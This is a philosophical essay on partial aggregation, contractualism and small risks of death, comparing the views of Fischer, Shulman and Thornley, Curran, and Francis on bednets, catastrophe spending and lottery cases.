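Malaria prevention is the favorite of Bob Fischer, in *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (2023), a post he wrote with an anonymous collaborator for the research group Rethink Priorities. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets. Fischer judges options ex ante and argues in three steps:

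1. We should prevent a few grave harms before any number of trivial ones.
2. The same goes for large and comparatively tiny chances of the same harm. If Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each, we should help Amy, although helping the others would save four times as many lives in expectation.
3. Bednets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work against extinction lowers anybody's.

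For people not yet born, the third step relies on the minuscule chance that any particular one of them will ever exist. For people alive today, it depends on how dangerous AI is and how much we can lower that danger. Fischer concedes that if both figures are high enough, even a contractualist should favor AI safety over bednets, but he doubts that most people's estimates are that high.

Readers of the post raised a more awkward problem. One of them put the chance that a bednet saves its user's life at about 0.3%, and thought the average was lower. If work against extinction lowered everyone's risk by 0.01 percentage points, the bednet user's claim would be 30 times as strong as anyone's claim to that work. But a patient who is certain to die without treatment would have a claim over 300 times as strong as the bednet user's. If a factor of 30 is enough to give bednets priority, the patient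 should take priority over bednets, even if her treatment costs a billion dollars.

Fischer endorsed another reader's suggestion that risks of death, however small, always count against other deaths. That preserves the case for bednets, but it gives up his second step and restores the case for preventing extinction, since cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points for each of eight billion people adds up to 800,000 lives. He also suggested comparing only the options a philanthropist takes seriously, and said his main point was that anyone who finds contractualism at all credible shouldn't give everything to work against extinction. Bednets do better ex post, the perspective he didn't adopt, because people's risks of dying from malaria are largely independent, so a big enough distribution is practically certain to save many lives.

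### Paying for one's own protection

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the same 2025 volume as Curran's, Shulman and Thornley defend spending to prevent catastrophes without appealing to longtermism. They estimate that Americans have about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion and, by their estimate, lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

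Each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points, saving at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value such reductions by how much people will pay to be slightly safer. Using a low official figure of $7 million per life and a steep discount for the ten-year wait, Shulman and Thornley value the measures at $646 billion. About $517 billion of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the measures are worth their cost even if future generations count for nothing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk, again with no value placed on future generations.

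Anti-aggregative views forbid adding up small individual benefits to reach a total like 181,500 lives. Each American's chance of survival rises by 0.055 percentage points, almost the same as for each resident below the volcano, and Donald's complaint is about 1,800 times as strong. If the $400 billion would otherwise save patients like him, the anti-aggregative objection to spending it this way applies even when the case for the spending doesn't rely on longtermism.

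But the money needn't come from Donald. If all Americans split the cost evenly, each would pay about $1,200 for measures worth almost $2,000 to her on average. Someone who pays for her own protection and thinks it worth the price has no complaint ex ante, and justifying the measures to her doesn't require adding her gain to anyone else's. Some people would lose out, because taxes don't fall evenly and people differ in what they would pay for safety, but their complaints would be about losing money rather than about near-certain death.

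Shulman and Thornley also argue that a government that funded every measure that passes this test would lower the risk of extinction or permanent collapse almost as much as one that put the far future first, because the best work on AI and pandemics already passes. The main exception is refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilization. Such refuges would do little for most people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations. If that were $5 a year per American, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

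## A rival view on which small risks of death still count

Arthur discounts each citizen's complaint for probability and then asks whether the discounted complaint is relevant to a dying patient's. Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that a longtermist could reverse the order. If the catastrophe happens, all 100 million citizens die, and one complaint of death is obviously relevant to another. So Arthur could add up all the citizens' complaints and only then discount the total. That gives 50 deaths against ten, which favors the research.

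Curran answers with a case about air travel. A new flight path would save a great many passengers time, but planes would pass over a remote island, and its one inhabitant would have a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. Opening the route seems fine. But if we judge relevance before discounting, the islander has a full complaint of death, which makes the passengers' complaints irrelevant, so we may not open the route however small the risk. Curran's 2022 paper uses a similar example to explain why ex post views need a discount at all.

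This defeats the procedure as stated, but Curran needs to show more. In the flight path case, the problem is that one person's remote risk of death excludes everybody else's complaints. Arthur's case raises a separate question, whether a certain death excludes remote risks of death. Someone could apply the discount in the flight path case but not in Arthur's.

### New Yorkers and Texans

Francis (2024) builds a theory on that difference in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, a Global Priorities Institute working paper. Francis assumes partial aggregation and asks how to extend it to risk. In June 2026, Francis's publication list on PhilPeople still gave no journal for the paper. Francis cites Curran's 2022 paper for the point that both standard perspectives favor the few. In the 2025 article, Curran thanks Francis for comments but doesn't discuss the theory.

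In the main case, Deaths vs Risks of Death, there is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, and 100 Texans face certain death. You know everyone by name, and you can either remove the risk or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation. As in Arthur's case, the risk is all-or-nothing, so a New Yorker's complaint is one ten-thousandth as strong as a Texan's, both ex ante and ex post.

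Francis thinks we should protect the New Yorkers, and argues for this with a case where the deaths are certain. A lottery will pick exactly 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die. We can save whoever is picked, or save one Californian named Ted. On the standard ex ante view, each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is irrelevant when compared with Ted's certain death, so we should save Ted. Francis finds this plainly false. In a more extreme version, a trillion of a quintillion people on other planets will die, and the standard view still seems to favor saving Ted's left hand over saving the trillion.

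Frick tries to solve this by adding a second kind of reason, based on how much people's lives improve. Francis replies that these reasons would have to let deaths add up without letting headaches add up to outweigh a death. Any account that did this would already be a theory of partial aggregation under risk, and it would disagree with the ex ante view about Ted.

The other premise is a principle Francis calls the Individualist Restriction on Claims. It says that the strength and relevance of a person's claim against a risk can't depend on

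- how many equally strong claims compete with it, as long as at least one does, or
- whether we can satisfy it together with other people's claims.

Francis derives this principle from the separateness of persons. If headaches can't gain force against a death by being numerous, then whether a claim is relevant must depend on comparing it with other claims one at a time. The principle is weaker than Scanlon's restriction, because it allows us to add up claims once we know which are relevant. Even a utilitarian could accept it, by holding that every claim is always relevant.

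With both premises in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. We should save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted, so each New Yorker's claim against a one-in-10,000 risk of death is relevant to a certain death.
2. Take away all the New Yorkers but one and leave her risk as it was. Her claim is still relevant, since its relevance can't depend on whether we can satisfy other claims along with it.
3. Now put the others back, but tie their fates to hers, so that all of them die or none do. For the same reason, her claim is still relevant.
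4. So small risks of death are always relevant to certain death, even when the risks are all-or-nothing.

Once the New Yorkers' claims count, they add up to 800 deaths against 100.

Curran can accept the verdict in the first step if she judges ex post, because 800 people are certain to die and their complaints are as strong as Ted's. But she would say that those complaints belong to whoever loses the lottery, and that they become weaker once the risk is all-or-nothing. To rule out this reply, Francis needs an argument against the ex post view.

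### Ninety-nine million lottery tickets

That argument compares three lotteries, each with 100 million numbered tickets and one deadly number. In each case we can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. Francis assumes that a broken finger is irrelevant when weighed against a near-certain death, but that 99 million broken fingers add up to more harm than one death.

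| Case | Who holds tickets | Each entrant's risk of death | Chance that somebody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Lottery | Ted holds 99 million | 99% | 99% |
| Fair Lottery | 99 million people hold one each | 1 in 100 million | 99% |
| Single-Person Fair Lottery | Bill holds one | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million |

An ex post view must treat the first two cases alike, since somebody will almost certainly die in both. We clearly have to save Ted in Unfair Lottery, so we also have to stop Fair Lottery, and the broken fingers are therefore irrelevant there. But when only Bill is at risk, we may prevent the broken fingers instead, so they are relevant in his case. After all, people drive patients with broken fingers to hospital, even though there is roughly one fatal injury for every ten million car trips in the United States, and some of the victims are pedestrians.

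Every entrant in Fair Lottery runs the same risk as Bill, so the fingers lose their relevance only because more people run that risk, which the Individualist Restriction forbids.

A defender of the ex post view can reply that one of the entrants will very probably die, and that this person, whoever it is, has a strong claim. Michael Otsuka has argued along these lines that the victim will be a real person. Francis asks who holds the claim. Suppose it is Bill, because his number will in fact come up. Now suppose he is alone in the lottery with the same ticket. If his claim is still strong, what we ought to do depends on a number nobody knows yet. If it is now weak, its earlier strength depended on other people being at risk. Saying that the lottery is truly random, so that there is no fact yet about who holds the claim, doesn't help either. Bill definitely lacks a strong claim when he is alone,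 so by the restriction he definitely lacks one when others are at risk too. The same is true of every other entrant, so nobody holds the strong claim.

Francis considers one ex post view that does respect the restriction and also puts relevance before discounting. We look at each possible outcome separately, drop the claims that are irrelevant within it, and weight the rest by the outcome's probability. This view gives the right answer in the flight path case, because in nearly every outcome no plane crashes and the passengers' claims count. It also implies that Arthur should fund the research. But it gives the wrong answer in Unfair Lottery. In the 1% of outcomes where Ted would survive anyway, the claims of people with broken fingers count, and enough of them together outweigh his 99% risk of death. As far as Francis knows, nobody holds this view.

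### Three kinds of strength

In Voorhoeve's rule, a claim's strength does three jobs, and philosophers have usually assumed that one number can do them all. Francis separates them:

- *Aggregative strength* is how much a claim adds to the total, if it is relevant.
- *Relevance-retaining strength* is how well it stays relevant when it competes with stronger claims.
- *Irrelevance-making strength* is how far it can exclude other claims.

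On Francis's theory, the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View, the first and third depend on a person's expected loss, which is discounted for probability. The second depends on the most she could lose, with no discount. A claim counts if its relevance-retaining strength is high enough compared with the greatest irrelevance-making strength among the claims against it. We then choose the option that satisfies the largest total of the claims that count.

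Suppose again that death has a strength of 1 and lateness 0.00001, and that the islander's risk is one in ten million.

| Claim | Adds to the total | Stays relevant as | Excludes others as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger (certain delay) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Islander (tiny risk of death) | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Patient (certain death) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Citizen (risk cut by five in ten million) | 0.0000005 | 1 | 0.0000005 |

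The islander's claim is far too weak to exclude the passengers' claims, so we may open the route. In Late Train, the man on the track faces certain death, so his claim does exclude claims to avoid the delays. In Arthur's case, each citizen could lose her life, so her claim stays relevant to a patient's. The citizens' claims add up to 50 deaths and the patients' to ten, so Arthur should fund the research. The same reasoning, without any appeal to a larger program, implies that we should protect the city below the volcano, because its residents' claims add up to 5,000 deaths against Donald's one.

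Francis mentions other advantages of the theory. If a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease but gives each a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 100 will die. On this theory, no child has a claim against the vaccine as long as it is in every child's interest beforehand. The theory also handles the worry that almost anything we do will eventually kill somebody through some chain of accidents. An ex post view might have to treat every moderate benefit as irrelevant because of such accidents, but Francis's theory looks at each person's prospects, which the accidents barely change.

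Taken literally, though, the rule gives the wrong answer in a variant of Late Train. Suppose that braking also gives each passenger a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal fall. Each passenger could now lose her life, so her claim is relevant to the man's, and the rule counts her whole expected loss, including the delay. The claims of ten million passengers then outweigh the man's. Francis could fix this by splitting each claim and counting only the risk of death, which would add up to 0.00001 expected deaths for the whole train.

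More seriously, the theory has no lower limit on probability. When lives are at stake on both sides, the choice depends on the expected number of lives saved, however remote the chance of saving them. So Francis's theory lacks the protection against Pascal's Mugging that Curran counts in favor of the ex post view.

### Where Curran and Francis part ways

Francis has to reject the Sacrifice Test, since a citizen's claim fails it and yet counts on Francis's theory.

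Harry's duty to cross the road is consistent with both views, because Francis can say that Harry's risk counts but is outweighed by the child's much larger one. This explanation and Curran's give different verdicts only when many people bear the risk. Suppose that saving the child required ten million people each to run a separate one-in-a-million risk of death. Each person, considered alone, seems as bound to help as Harry is, yet about ten people would die to save one. So even if each person would have a duty to help when considered alone, that can't show that her risk stops mattering when millions of others run the same risk.

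Curran agrees that those ten deaths matter, because they give someone or other a strong ex post complaint. But if the ten million would either all die or all survive, she would save the child. The drawback of her position is that the complaints on that side then no longer count, purely because of how the risks are correlated, even though nobody's own risk has changed. She again defends this by appealing to what the chooser could say to the people he doesn't help.

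Francis challenges defenders of the ex post view to explain why, if a claim's standing may depend on what happens to other people, the headaches can't count because together they are worse than a death. The challenge applies to Curran, since she relies partly on the separateness of persons. She could appeal instead to the intuition about Late Train or to respect. But Francis doesn't think that someone who protects the New Yorkers disrespects the Texans, even if it turns out to be the wrong choice. Curran suspects that it would be disrespectful, and neither gives much of an argument to someone who feels the opposite.

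### Migraines against a random death

Francis's theory also has a consequence that many people will dislike. Suppose a lottery will kill one Californian, while everyone in Texas will get a migraine. Each Californian faces only a tiny risk, so none has a claim strong enough to exclude the migraines from consideration. If there are enough Texans, the theory implies that we should prevent the migraines and let the Californian die. The standard ex ante view has the same implication.

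Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses cases of risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. As Francis reports the objection, it would be bizarre to put saving a named person from death ahead of preventing any number of migraines, yet let migraines outweigh the death of someone we can't name. A view that does this also fails to securely capture the intuition that made partial aggregation attractive.

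Francis replies that the difference matters morally. A particular person who is certain to die without help has a powerful complaint against being left to die, and nobody in the Californian lottery has such a complaint. If only one Californian faced the risk, we could surely ignore it, as people do when they drive to the pharmacy for aspirin. Under the Individualist Restriction, we could also ignore it when everyone in the state faces it.

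Francis supports this with the example of in-flight entertainment systems. By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. The systems make up between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them kills about 100 to 330 people a year. Even so, it is far from obvious that airlines must stop offering in-flight entertainment. But if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping production would look much stronger.

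The example shows that intuitions differ, but it also makes the victims hard to trace, which may partly explain why their deaths trouble us less. Francis concedes that anyone who still thinks we must prevent the random death should probably give up the Individualist Restriction.

The theory's verdicts also form a cycle. We should save Ted rather than prevent any number of broken fingers, and save the 800 New Yorkers rather than Ted. But a broken finger is surely serious enough to count against a one-in-10,000 risk of death, so enough broken fingers outweigh the 800 New Yorkers. Francis isn't troubled by such cycles, because partial aggregation already produces them in cases without risk.

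Francis's theory also has trouble with repeated choices. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (2018), summarized on PhilArchive, Seth Lazar notes that enough headaches can outweigh a low risk of death in a single choice, but that such risks add up over many choices. Suppose we approve ten million flight paths over the same island one at a time, and each adds a one-in-ten-million risk of killing the islander. Francis's theory allows each one, although together they give the islander a 63% chance of dying. If we had to approve all ten million at once, the islander's claim would exclude the passengers' claims and we would have to refuse. Curran's defense of disaster programs has a similar weakness.

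Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that Horton's challenge is not specific to risk, since the same arguments work when every outcome is certain. On this account, partial aggregation conflicts with a set of principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and Wu rejects those principles. If this account is right, the islander's case is a problem for partial aggregation in general, including the version Curran discusses.

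### Superman and the unborn

Any ex ante view has to say how we pick out the people whose prospects we compare. Francis illustrates the difficulty with a case in which a villain infects a whole city with a virus. The virus will kill Superman and harm everyone else badly, though not quite badly enough for their harms to be relevant to a certain death. We can cure either Superman or everyone else, but not both. We know that Superman is either Clark Kent or Bruce Wayne, with equal probability. If we pick people out by their legal names, two men each have a 50% risk of death, the other harms are relevant to that risk, and we should cure the many. If we pick him out as "Superman", one man faces certain death and we should save him.

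Steuwer's ranking uses labels such as "the person who loses most". If those labels are legitimate, someone in Fair Lottery does have a claim against a 99% risk of death, and Francis's objection to ex post views fails.

Francis proposes a rule for cases in which the chooser and everyone affected have the same information. Each person who thinks she is at risk gets one label, and the claim attached to it must match her own estimate of her risk. In Fair Lottery everyone puts her risk at one in 100 million, so nobody can hold the 99% claim. Francis argues that this fits the purpose of comparing claims individually, which is to see the situation from each person's perspective. The rule doesn't solve the Superman case, because Superman has information about his identity that we lack.

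None of this affects Arthur's choice, since the citizens all share one fate, but it matters more for the far future. People who don't exist yet have no estimate of their own risk for a label to match, and those who are born later will know things about their situation that we can't. Francis's rule therefore doesn't settle how to assign their claims. To apply the theory to them, we would also need an account of whose prospects we are comparing.
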